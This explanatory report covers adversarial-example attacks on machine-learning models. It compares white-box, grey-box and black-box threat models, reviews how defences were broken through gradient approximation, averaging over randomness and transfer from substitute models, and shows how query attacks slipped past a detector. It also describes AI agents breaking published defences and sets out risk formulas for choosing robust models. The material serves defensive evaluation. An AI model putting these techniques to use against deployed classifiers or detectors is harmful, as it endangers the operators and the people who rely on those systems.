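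These cases are break-ins, and none shows a criminal using an agent to build adversarial examples. An agent could probably help, since the methods are public and much of the work is programming. But agents also make it easier to steal passwords, write phishing pages and search for software flaws. Attackers will turn to adversarial examples in large numbers only if agents help more with those attacks than with the alternatives, or if defenders block the alternatives first.

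## Which attacker to assume: the arguments for each

A developer who tests a model against adversarial examples must decide what the attacker knows. Records of past incidents are little help, because computed attacks may be rare or may go unrecognised. Many researchers assume the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this as the most common way to evaluate robustness, partly because it allows the strongest attacks and partly because researchers now publish many models and defences. Critics reply that few real attackers have such access, and that insisting on this assumption has held back defences that would work well enough in practice.

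The argument for white-box testing is that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design, that a model safe from the best-informed attacker is also safe from less informed ones, and that some defences passed weaker tests but later failed.

### Secret designs and secret weights

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply this principle to neural networks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model.

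They do allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out from the model's answers. A new random number drawn for each input qualifies, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Keeping a network's weights secret is a weak defense. If they leak, replacing them means retraining the network, and many adversarial examples would probably still work on the new version because they often transfer between models. Attackers can also learn enough from a model's answers to train a useful substitute without seeing the weights.

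Experiments on AI agents suggest that a defence can depend heavily on the attacker not knowing about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several ways of cleaning the pages that agents view. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40 per cent against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3 per cent against one who did. The test used only 60 pages, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

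Kerckhoffs's principle alone does not justify giving the attacker the weights, though, because a defender could treat them as the key. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries, but they do not include the weights in this minimum. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows exactly how the developer trained the network but does not have its weights. It recommends testing against this attacker as well as a white-box one. The case for assuming that attackers have the weights therefore depends on how often attackers obtain them in practice.

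### How secrecy is lost

Attackers do not need the exact weights if they can train a good enough copy of the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by researchers at the security company Kaspersky on their own malware detector. The researchers assumed that customers uploaded a file's features to a cloud service and got back only a verdict. They collected verdicts on harmless and malicious files, trained a substitute model on them, and used it to create files that evaded the detector. The queries in such an attack can all be ordinary files, so a monitor that flags long runs of nearly identical inputs may not detect it.

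Leaks can expose the model itself. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces and government agencies, left source code and security credentials on a misconfigured server, where researchers at the firm SpiderSilk found them. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a criminal could have used the credentials to download information about the models, then used their own computer to prepare attacks without any operator seeing the queries.

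An app that runs a network on the phone has to contain the weights, and its developer may not have encrypted them. A 2021 study cited by Apruzzese and colleagues found that 41 per cent of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. Owners can inspect larger products too, as researchers did when they analysed their Tesla's firmware.

Many companies now build on models whose weights are public. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. One of the two committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without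 disclosing where it came from.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives three examples from the report. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

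The chairmen worry about dependence on China, not adversarial examples, and the named companies mostly use the models for text and code. But the same reasoning applies to an image model from any country. Anyone who identifies the base model can mount a grey-box attack, though a downloaded copy of it is less useful against a company that has adapted its model, as Airbnb and Anysphere did.

Replacing a model after such a discovery can take a long time. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, though it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. The chairmen also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help buyers find out which weaknesses a product had inherited, but attackers could use published lists in the same way.

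These cases are good evidence that a company shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, but they don't show that any particular model will leak. A company that trains its own network, keeps it on its own servers and limits queries might keep the weights secret for as long as it uses them.

### The best-informed attacker

An attacker who has the weights can still ignore them and send queries or train a substitute. So if two attackers have the same goal, perturbation budget and access to the service, and only one has the weights, that one can use every attack the other can, and more. For any model, this means that

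lowest accuracy under any white-box attack ≤ lowest accuracy under any black-box attack.

If a network stays 60 per cent accurate under the best possible white-box attack, no black-box attacker with the same budget can push its accuracy any lower. This is why Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness in a white-box test implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

The inequality is certain for attackers with less information, but it does not cover attackers who can change the image in more ways. A network that resists every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value may still fail when someone rotates the picture or blurs a logo. Carlini and colleagues accept that a fixed budget does not match real threats well. They defend it as a minimum standard, since a network that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

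The inequality also refers to the best possible attack, which nobody can be sure they have found. A tester can only report the lowest accuracy under the attacks they tried, and accuracy under the best attack may be far lower.

White-box tests can be useful even if no attacker will ever have the weights. Carlini and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal failures that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss, such as those that occur in one in a billion random cases. That is a reason to search for the worst case in a car's vision system, whether or not anyone intends to attack it.

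### Defences that passed weak tests

The third premise has the most evidence behind it. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left attackers without a useful gradient. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

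The one-layer model of cats and dogs shows how a defence can hide the gradient without making the model safer. Suppose the model first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17/255, which leaves 16 brightness levels instead of 256. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But if the attacker moves every value by 1/255 in the worst direction, about one value in 17 crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 17/255. The average change is still 1/255, and the score moves by about 5.9, as it did without rounding.

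To attack such a model, Athalye and colleagues apply the rounding when they compute the output but ignore it when they compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. If a defence changes each picture at random, they average the gradient over many random versions. The table gives four of the results. The defences were tested on different pictures and budgets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

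| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported, per cent | Accuracy under the new attack, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | 50 | 0 |
| Removing pixels and filling them in, or rebuilding the picture from patches | Over 60 | 0 |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | 32.8 | 0 |
| Moving the picture towards more typical ones | 46 | 9 |

Averaging over random versions of the input was enough to make a stronger attack work against the random resizing defence, though the defence's designers had dismissed that attack as "computationally impossible".

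The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Another defence combined adversarial training with the first method in the table. Its designers reported 80 per cent accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30 per cent. The combination did much worse than adversarial training alone because its designers had trained the network on examples from an attack that could not find its real weaknesses.

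The researchers included every defence at the conference that fitted their criteria, so they had not picked easy targets. Other reviews found the same pattern. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites one that defeated ten detection methods and another that defeated thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. Both used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the defence.

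The problem has continued with newer defences that clean a picture in many small, random steps before classifying it. A white-box attacker has to compute the gradient through all those steps, which can take more memory than a computer has, so testers have often used approximations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute the exact gradient with less memory. According to the paper, without such attacks, a defence's high accuracy may reflect the limits of the test.

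Finding these flaws used to take experts, but AI agents may soon do much of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for each defence and asked them to break the defence. The highest success rates were 75 per cent on defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 21 per cent on defences in researchers' original code. These results date from March 2025. Models have since become much better at programming, so the 21 per cent figure is probably far too low for current agents.

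### The objection that white-box attackers are unrealistic

Eykholt and colleagues accept that many defences failed, but think researchers drew the wrong lesson. They argue that reviewers now allow attackers almost any access while expecting defences to be nearly perfect. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. They also found that all 31 evasion defences in a widely used software library either filter the model's inputs or make the model more robust. Unlike ordinary security systems, none of these defences monitors users or responds to suspicious behaviour.

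The main example Eykholt and colleagues use is a published attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests for records so that one forbidden request no longer stands out. The attack paper assumes this person has white-box access to the detection model, because people can extract models through queries. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would send thousands of queries to a security system that only the IT department can use. Someone in the IT department might have that access, but could probably bypass the detector entirely.

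The attacker also needs to know what other staff have requested. With complete knowledge of the log, the attack hid the forbidden request 77 per cent of the time and the extra requests 100 per cent of the time. With partial knowledge, the figures were 70 and 25 per cent. Even 30 per cent of an average week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for a week would observe about 140. This gap is a strong objection to the claim that the attack is realistic, but it does not show that the model is robust. An IT employee who sold a copy of the model would remove much of the difficulty.

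To show what a defender could do outside the model, Eykholt and colleagues added Blacklight, the detector that compares new queries with earlier ones, to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector stored the last 50 queries. Square Attack succeeded undetected in 13 of 100 trials. That number rose to 23 when the attacker sent 35 harmless images between attack steps, and with more images the attack almost always succeeded. The attacker would have to guess how many to send, and the extra queries would give the operator time to respond.

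They also report that Blacklight stopped projected gradient descent in 93 of 100 trials, but this figure is much less relevant. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient on their own computer and send only the finished picture, so the detector receives a single query. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that a robust model is necessary against an attacker who already has a finished adversarial example.

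The test itself also has a problem. Without a detector, both attacks eventually fooled the adversarially trained network in all 100 trials, even though it was 52 per cent accurate in a standard test with projected gradient descent at the same budget. The changes may have accumulated over repeated rounds until they exceeded the budget. If so, the experiment still shows that the queries resembled one another, but its count of the rounds an attack needs is unreliable.

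Another objection to the white-box standard is that defending against white-box attacks can make a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the same study, adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 2 to 52 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93 to 83 per cent. If all errors are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when more than about 17 per cent of inputs are white-box attacks. If an error caused by an attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues agree that where attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable. They would still want the white-box test, so that developers know what risk they are accepting.

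### The case for studying black-box attacks

The argument for assuming a black-box attacker has four premises: most attackers lack the model's weights, hiding the weights does not remove the risk, only black-box tests can measure how much protection hiding them gives, and some defences make sense only against attackers who lack them.

Apruzzese and colleagues support the first premise, writing that most attackers cannot directly observe the models in commercial products and sometimes cannot even reach them. The main objection is that the growing use of open-weight models will make the premise false for more and more products. The premise is still plausible for a company that trains its own classifier, though the company also has to consider leaks.

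The success of substitute and query attacks on commercial models supports the second premise, that hiding a model's weights leaves some risk. But Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that an attacker with little access would go to such trouble when simple tricks work. They see security as a matter of economics, in which a defence succeeds if it makes an attack cost more than it is worth. They also found that 80 per cent of the 88 papers they reviewed ran their experiments on standard benchmarks, so many successful attacks are weak evidence about real products. Both points are reasons to expect fewer attacks than laboratory results suggest, but neither contradicts the premise.

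The third premise is the hardest to dispute. A white-box test measures how a network performs once secrecy has failed, so it can't show how much secrecy helps. In Eykholt and colleagues' standard tests, an ordinary network was 2 per cent accurate under projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, and 43 per cent accurate under Square Attack, a black-box one. By this measure, hiding the weights preserved about 40 percentage points of accuracy. A tester who ran only the white-box attack would have concluded that the network had almost no defence.

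But that difference depends on the attacks used. A more persistent query attack would narrow it, and it can disappear, as it did in Krone and colleagues' test of a robust CIFAR-10 model. A company that wants to know how much protection secrecy gives has to run the best available attack of each kind on its own model and keep the comparison up to date.

The fourth premise concerns defences that would appear worthless in a white-box test. Query limits, account checks and less detailed answers can hinder an attacker who depends on the service, but they do nothing against one who runs the model on their own computer. Frequent retraining can also help because it makes a copied model out of date, though it helps less if each new version has nearly the same weaknesses as the last.

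A recent defence alters the confidence scores that customers see so that they lead a query attack in the wrong direction. Some earlier defences added random noise to the scores, but an attacker can remove noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead adds a fixed bias. If each score is

true score + bias + noise,

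averaging makes the noise shrink but leaves the bias. The defence held up against averaging and against another adaptive attack that looks for patterns in a defence's behaviour. But someone with the weights can compute the true scores, and an attack that uses only labels can ignore the scores altogether. Such a defence is worth considering for a service whose customers need scores, as long as the operator doesn't mistake it for a robust model.

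### The danger of false comfort

Many supporters of white-box testing fear that mistake. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argued that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, but that progress against black-box attacks was real. Its evidence for the black-box progress was a competition in which the attackers had no access to the model and did not know which defence they faced.

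Carlini and colleagues would consider that evidence weak. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker an absolute minimum. Carlini and David Wagner included this "zero-knowledge" attacker in a 2017 paper on detection methods to show that some methods failed even against it. Both now regret not making that purpose explicit and ask others not to cite the paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

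This criticism applies only to some black-box tests. An attacker can lack the weights but know the defence in detail, as the "translucent-box" attacker does, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't rule out testing against such an attacker. The result is useful evidence about a service that keeps its weights secret, but it becomes misleading if the company later publishes the weights, sells the software to the public or turns out to have used a public base model.

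### What "weaker" means

Researchers often call black-box attackers weaker than white-box attackers, meaning that they have less information about the model. A query attack can still succeed where a particular gradient attack fails.

One cause is the way computers round numbers. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that read marks on ballots and found that some gave white-box attacks a gradient of exactly zero. For a network with two labels, the slope of the loss with respect to the lead of the correct label's score is

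p − 1,

where p is the probability of the correct label. In 32-bit arithmetic, a common format, the computer rounds p to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17. The slope is then zero, and so is every entry of the gradient for the pixels. The network looks robust because the attack has nothing to follow. A different loss function solved the problem without any change to the network.

Compressed models for phones can have the same flaw, because they round their weights and intermediate results to a few levels. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), attackers can get around the rounding by computing an adversarial example on an uncompressed substitute. Such transfer attacks often have a higher success rate against compressed models than against uncompressed ones.

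Räber and colleagues tested two defences that compress and reconstruct each picture before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used the true gradient, computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks. The other, which produces more realistic pictures, resisted every type of attack they tried. Against that defence, attacks using the true gradient were usually the strongest or close to it, as one would expect if the gradient was not misleading. A tester who used only the gradient attack might have recommended either defence.

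A black-box method can also be the most effective part of a white-box attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that takes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the predictions of its layers with an unusual voting rule. They had the weights, but the voting rule made the gradient useless, so they replaced it with a simple average, built adversarial examples on this modified copy and transferred them to the original. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 pictures from each collection.

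| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy, per cent | CIFAR-100 accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, transferred from the modified copy | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

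The transfer step lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 percentage points, more than any other improvement to projected gradient descent. None of the techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mostly takes patience with known methods, and that a standard package of attacks is not enough.

An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' attack study reported incorrect results because a bug allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished pictures and check them with a separate program, which would be a useful precaution for any study in this field.

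Carlini and colleagues recommend that white-box evaluations include at least one attack that uses no gradient, one that uses only labels, and one transferred from a similar model. If any of these succeeds more often than the gradient attack, the gradient is probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a single step works better than many, random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails, or allowing larger changes to the input brings no more successes.

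A defence can show no warning signs and still fail. Carlini and colleagues note that models with random steps often also defeat query attacks, because the answers change between queries. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) argues that defences need both white-box and black-box tests, but it left query attacks out of its experiments because even slight randomness made them perform poorly. A failed query attack on a randomised model is weak evidence of safety unless the attacker has tried to average out the randomness.

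Testers should also combine the results picture by picture, counting the network as fooled if any attack succeeds. Suppose a gradient attack fools a network on 50 of 100 pictures and a query attack fools it on 45, with 20 pictures in both groups. The network's accuracy is 50 per cent against the gradient attack alone, but an attacker who can use both fools it on 75 pictures, which lowers its accuracy to 25 per cent.

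## From attack results to an estimate of risk

A network that attackers can fool on 75 of 100 pictures may still pose little risk if hardly anyone attacks it or if its mistakes are cheap. Risk is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by its cost. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. For a service that handles many inputs,

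expected loss per input = a × s × c,

where a is the share of inputs that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that succeed, and c is the average cost of a success.

Attack tests measure only s, and the result depends on what the tester lets the attacker know. This assumption about the attacker's knowledge also affects a, because many people can send a picture to a service but few have its weights. Suppose that 1,000 people attack a service. Ten have the weights and succeed 98 per cent of the time, while the other 990 see only the service's answers and succeed 20 per cent of the time. The operator would expect about 208 successful attacks. Applying the white-box rate to everyone would give 980, which would be realistic only if the weights leaked widely.

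### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues use this definition of risk to compare an ordinary model with a robust one. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust model has accuracy A − z, where z is the accuracy lost in making it robust. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. The expected costs per input are then

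ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and cancelling the common terms gives

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacked inputs, and the right side is what it loses on the rest. If an attack error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, so that r = cₐ/cₙ, the two models break even at

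z = prA / (1 − p + pr).

The robust model is the better choice if it loses less accuracy than this limit. With equal costs, r is 1 and the limit is pA. The simplified equation is missing a z after cₙ in both the paper and the 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues, but their result for equal costs is correct.

In their example, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks. The limit is then 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Few robust models come that close to the accuracy of an ordinary one. But if each attack error does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 48 points. A robust model at that limit would be wrong more than half the time, and nobody would run it, so the operator should also consider having people check the answers or not using a model at all.

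The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every attack succeeds. One way to relax it is to count only successful attacks in p and treat failed ones as ordinary inputs. In the table, accuracy is still 95 per cent, and 1 per cent of inputs are attempted attacks. The two lower success rates come from the traffic-sign research described earlier. The average reported for attacks transferred between laboratory models was 51.6 per cent, and the rate on real cars was 6.67 per cent.

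| Attacks that succeed | Limit on z, equal costs | Limit on z, attack error costs 10 times as much | Limit on z, attack error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |
| 51.6 per cent | 0.49 points | 4.7 points | 32 points |
| 6.67 per cent | 0.06 points | 0.6 points | 5.9 points |

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier in the previous section by ten points. In the right-hand column, a loss of that size is worth accepting at the laboratory success rate but not at the rate measured on cars. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile can therefore depend on which attacker we assume, even when everyone agrees on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

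An operator also has to be careful about what counts as one attack. If someone sends 500 queries to prepare a single harmful picture, only the last one does any damage. Counting all 500 in p would make a robust model look far more valuable than it is.

Most companies do not know p. Raff and colleagues recommend regular audits, in which people carefully label a random sample of inputs and compare their labels with the model's answers. A successful attack shows up in the audit as a wrong answer, even if nobody recognises the cause, so p can be no higher than the model's overall error rate. To show that p is lower than that, the auditors have to work out which errors were caused by attacks. If they find none of these in 3,000 inputs, and would have recognised any, p is probably below 0.1 per cent.

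That is enough for a decision if a company loses as much from an attack as from an ordinary mistake, because the limit on z is below 0.1 points. It isn't enough for a bank that loses 100 times as much from a fraud as from an ordinary mistake, since the bank could still accept a loss of 8.6 points at p = 0.1 per cent. Where attacks are very expensive, an audit would need an enormous sample to show that they are rare enough to ignore.

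### What the comparison leaves out

The first formula ignores the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one. If D is the extra training cost divided by the number of inputs the model will handle, and all errors cost the same amount c, the break-even point is

c = D / (pA − z).

(Their longer equation has a minus sign where the first implies a plus, but this result follows from the plus.) Suppose the robust model costs an extra $99,000 to train, loses half a point of accuracy and handles a million inputs before the company has to retrain it. With p at 1 per cent and A at 95 per cent, it prevents a net 4,500 errors, so it pays only if an error costs more than $22. With ten million inputs, the threshold falls to $2.20. If the accuracy loss, z, is larger than pA, the robust model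 causes more errors than it prevents, and no cost per error can justify it.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model, partly because robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and a further loss of accuracy would then be hard to accept. But their own equation implies that robustness helps more when the ordinary model is more accurate. For a given z, the saving grows with A, because an attacker has more correct answers to overturn. The recommendation may still be right for most companies, but the argument for it has to be that attacks are rare.

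Raff and colleagues assume that the robust model resists every attack, which favours that model. With the CIFAR-10 classifier's measured accuracy under attack, adversarial training was worthwhile when more than about 17 per cent of inputs were attacks. If the classifier had resisted every attack, the threshold would have been about 11 per cent.

A fixed p is also unrealistic, because attackers respond to defences. Suppose a bank installs a robust model and most fraudsters give up, so p falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. If the bank put the new figure into the formula, the result would favour going back to the ordinary model, but the fraudsters would then return. The relevant p is the one the bank would face without the defence, which it can no longer observe. Attackers can also switch to a method that the model does not resist, so p falls for one kind of attack and rises for another.

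Finally, the formula compares only two models. A company might reduce p more cheaply by requiring a credit card before anyone can use the service, or reduce cₐ by delaying large payments for a day.

### Ratings for the average company

Raff and colleagues apply their model to three types of attack, each by a black-box, grey-box and white-box attacker.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
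|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Realistic" means that an attacker could reasonably expect to succeed and that a robust model would be an important defence. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but tools other than a robust model can stop them. For example, differential privacy can stop inversion by adding randomness so that outputs reveal little about any one person in the training data. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company has been negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that they would cost the attacker too much.

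The ratings are Raff and colleagues' judgements and were not measured. For evasion, they put p at "low" for black-box attackers, "medium" for grey-box and about zero for white-box, and they expect z to be low, medium and large, respectively. The choice of attacker therefore affects both sides of the comparison, since a defence against a better-informed attacker is likely to reduce accuracy more.

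They base their case for the middle column partly on a finding by Richards and colleagues that attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attacks. The 33 per cent figure is out of date for at least one type of model. In 2026, transfer attacks on commercial multimodal models succeeded in about two thirds to three quarters of attempts, although success was defined fairly generously.

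The white-box column depends heavily on Raff and colleagues' strict definition of a white-box attacker, who knows the algorithm and every defence and has a copy of the training data. Hardly anyone outside a company has all of that, but an attacker can compute gradients without the data. The label "impractical" is therefore little reassurance to a company that uses an open-weight model unchanged.

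Raff and colleagues say their ratings are for an average company and may not hold for a particular one. The governments, banks and model suppliers they consider most at risk are good cases for testing the table.

**Governments.** A hostile state has the resources to steal a model's weights, so p for white-box attacks is no longer close to zero. The thief needs to get into the network only once. With a stolen copy of a border agency's face-recognition model, a state could prepare attacks for years on its own computers, whereas altering records would require continued access to the agency's network. This makes it less convincing to object, as people usually do, that an intruder has easier ways to do harm, such as altering a record.

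The ratings fit banks better. Few fraudsters have a bank's weights, and each query may require an account or a loan application, so black-box and grey-box evasion are the main concerns. The case for a robust model comes from r, because stolen money is hard to recover. Nearly all published figures for z come from images, so a bank would have to measure the loss on its own payment data.

The table is least reliable for a company that sells its model to the public. Raff and colleagues classify the attack on Cylance's antivirus software as white-box evasion, which puts their clearest example of a company that needs robustness in a cell they label impractical. The cost term also changes, because an attack that works on one copy will probably work on every customer's copy.

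For all three, they recommend listing the models in use and the plausible attacks on each, making the riskiest models more robust, and changing the surrounding processes where that would be cheaper.

### Estimating the risk from transfer attacks

A company that wants to estimate s for transfer attacks has to guess which substitute the attacker will use, because it can't test every possible one. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a small, varied selection of substitutes.

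Cox and Bunzel start from the finding that adversarial examples fill large connected regions of the input space. In one earlier experiment, the changes that transferred between models spanned about 25 independent directions. The more directions a region spans, the more likely it is to overlap with another model's region. An attack transfers when it falls in the overlap. Two substitutes with nearly the same region would test the same weakness twice. Nobody can map the regions directly, so Cox and Bunzel use the similarity of the networks as a stand-in.

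Their measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester gives two networks the same set of pictures and records each network's internal responses. For each network, the tester then makes a table of how similar its response to every picture is to its response to every other picture. If the tables are K and L,

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC is a statistic that is large when two tables vary together. The score runs from 0 to 1. Two networks score highly if they find the same pairs of pictures alike, even if their layers have different sizes.

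Cox and Bunzel recommend the following procedure:

1. Compute the CKA score between the target and each available substitute.
2. Choose at least one substitute with a high score, about 0.55 or more, and at least one with a low score, about 0.35 or less.
3. Use more than two substitutes in total, and preferably five or more.
4. Build attacks on each substitute and try them on the target before releasing it.
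5. Estimate the overall risk from the results by regression, which fits a formula to measured data.

The proposal is a clear improvement on testing with whatever substitute is available, which may transfer badly. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so the paper doesn't show whether their selection predicts an attacker's success better than a random one would. They also don't specify the regression that would turn a handful of success rates into an estimate of risk.

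The thresholds come from convolutional image networks, most of which had scores between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another. A company with a multimodal model or a malware detector would have to find its own thresholds. The procedure also requires seeing the target's internal responses, so a customer who buys access to a closed service can't use it.

Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose attacks from five substitutes succeed 60, 50, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. The average is 29 per cent, but an attacker who knows which substitutes work well would succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Attackers can also use several substitutes at once, which worked far better against commercial models than using a single one. A company should therefore test combinations too.

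Even a perfect version of the method would estimate only s. The company would still need to estimate how often people attack it and how much a successful attack costs.

### What a test result should state

Success rates are useful in a risk estimate only if the test conditions match those of the expected attack. The table shows how much each condition can matter in results for image models and cars.

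| Condition | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Access level | With 10,000 queries, the best targeted attacks: 20 per cent from labels alone, nearly 100 per cent from all scores |
| Query budget | One label-only attack: 55 per cent with 50 queries, 100 per cent with 3,000 |
| Running time | One transfer attack: under 20 per cent after 40 steps, nearly 80 per cent when run for longer |
| Perturbation budget | One attack on commercial models: 4 per cent at 4/255, 80 per cent at 32/255 |
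| Success criterion | One attack on GPT-5.4: 75.4 per cent with a lenient threshold, 3.8 per cent with a strict one |
| Model or system | Stickers on traffic signs: 51.6 per cent on laboratory models, 6.67 per cent on cars |

The first and third rows come from Suya and colleagues. The first row also qualifies the earlier evidence that hiding a model's scores gives little protection. That evidence concerned untargeted attacks, and hiding the scores may greatly hinder an attacker who needs one specific wrong answer. The last row compares a rate measured mostly per video frame with a rate per drive.

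Running time is the condition researchers most often overlook. They usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, typically ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that a real attacker wouldn't care about the number of steps and would run the attack for as long as it helped or their resources allowed. When they instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of pictures, the ranking of some attacks changed. One attack that had looked slightly worse than another did better because it ran nearly twice as fast and so could take more steps in the same time.

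Testers must also decide when to stop an attack, and the right point is not obvious. In these experiments, the attacks fooled the substitute almost every time after a few steps, but their success against the target kept rising long afterwards. A tester who stopped as soon as the substitute was fooled would have reported a rate that was much too low. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked at about ten steps, while the attack kept improving against the substitute. Suya and colleagues recommend running an attack until its success on the target levels off. A tester can observe this but an attacker without queries cannot, so the result is closer to the best that attacker could do than to what they would typically achieve.

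Comparisons between attacks can also mislead if one attack had resources the other lacked. ODS-RGF used four substitute models to guide its queries, while the older Square Attack had none. For a fairer comparison, Suya and colleagues first tried a transfer attack from the same four models on each picture and used Square Attack only where that failed. The table gives the figures for this combined attack.

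| Attack | Uses the substitutes | Success, per cent | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100 | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7 | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | Yes | 100 | 117 |

An operator who relied on the original comparison might have set an alarm at 1,000 queries per customer, believing that the best attacks needed more. The combined attack would usually have finished in far fewer queries.

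Easy tests can hide such differences because almost any attack will fool an undefended model if the budget is large and any wrong label counts. Suya and colleagues therefore want researchers to include targeted attacks, smaller budgets and robust models. Attacks differ more in these settings, and companies are more likely to need results for them.

### What the law and standards require

The AI Act will require some companies to deal with adversarial examples, but it doesn't specify which attacker to assume. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It also requires technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for inputs designed to make the model err. It sets no perturbation budget, access level or maximum success rate, so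 a query limit and a robust model could both count as measures, even though they stop different attackers.

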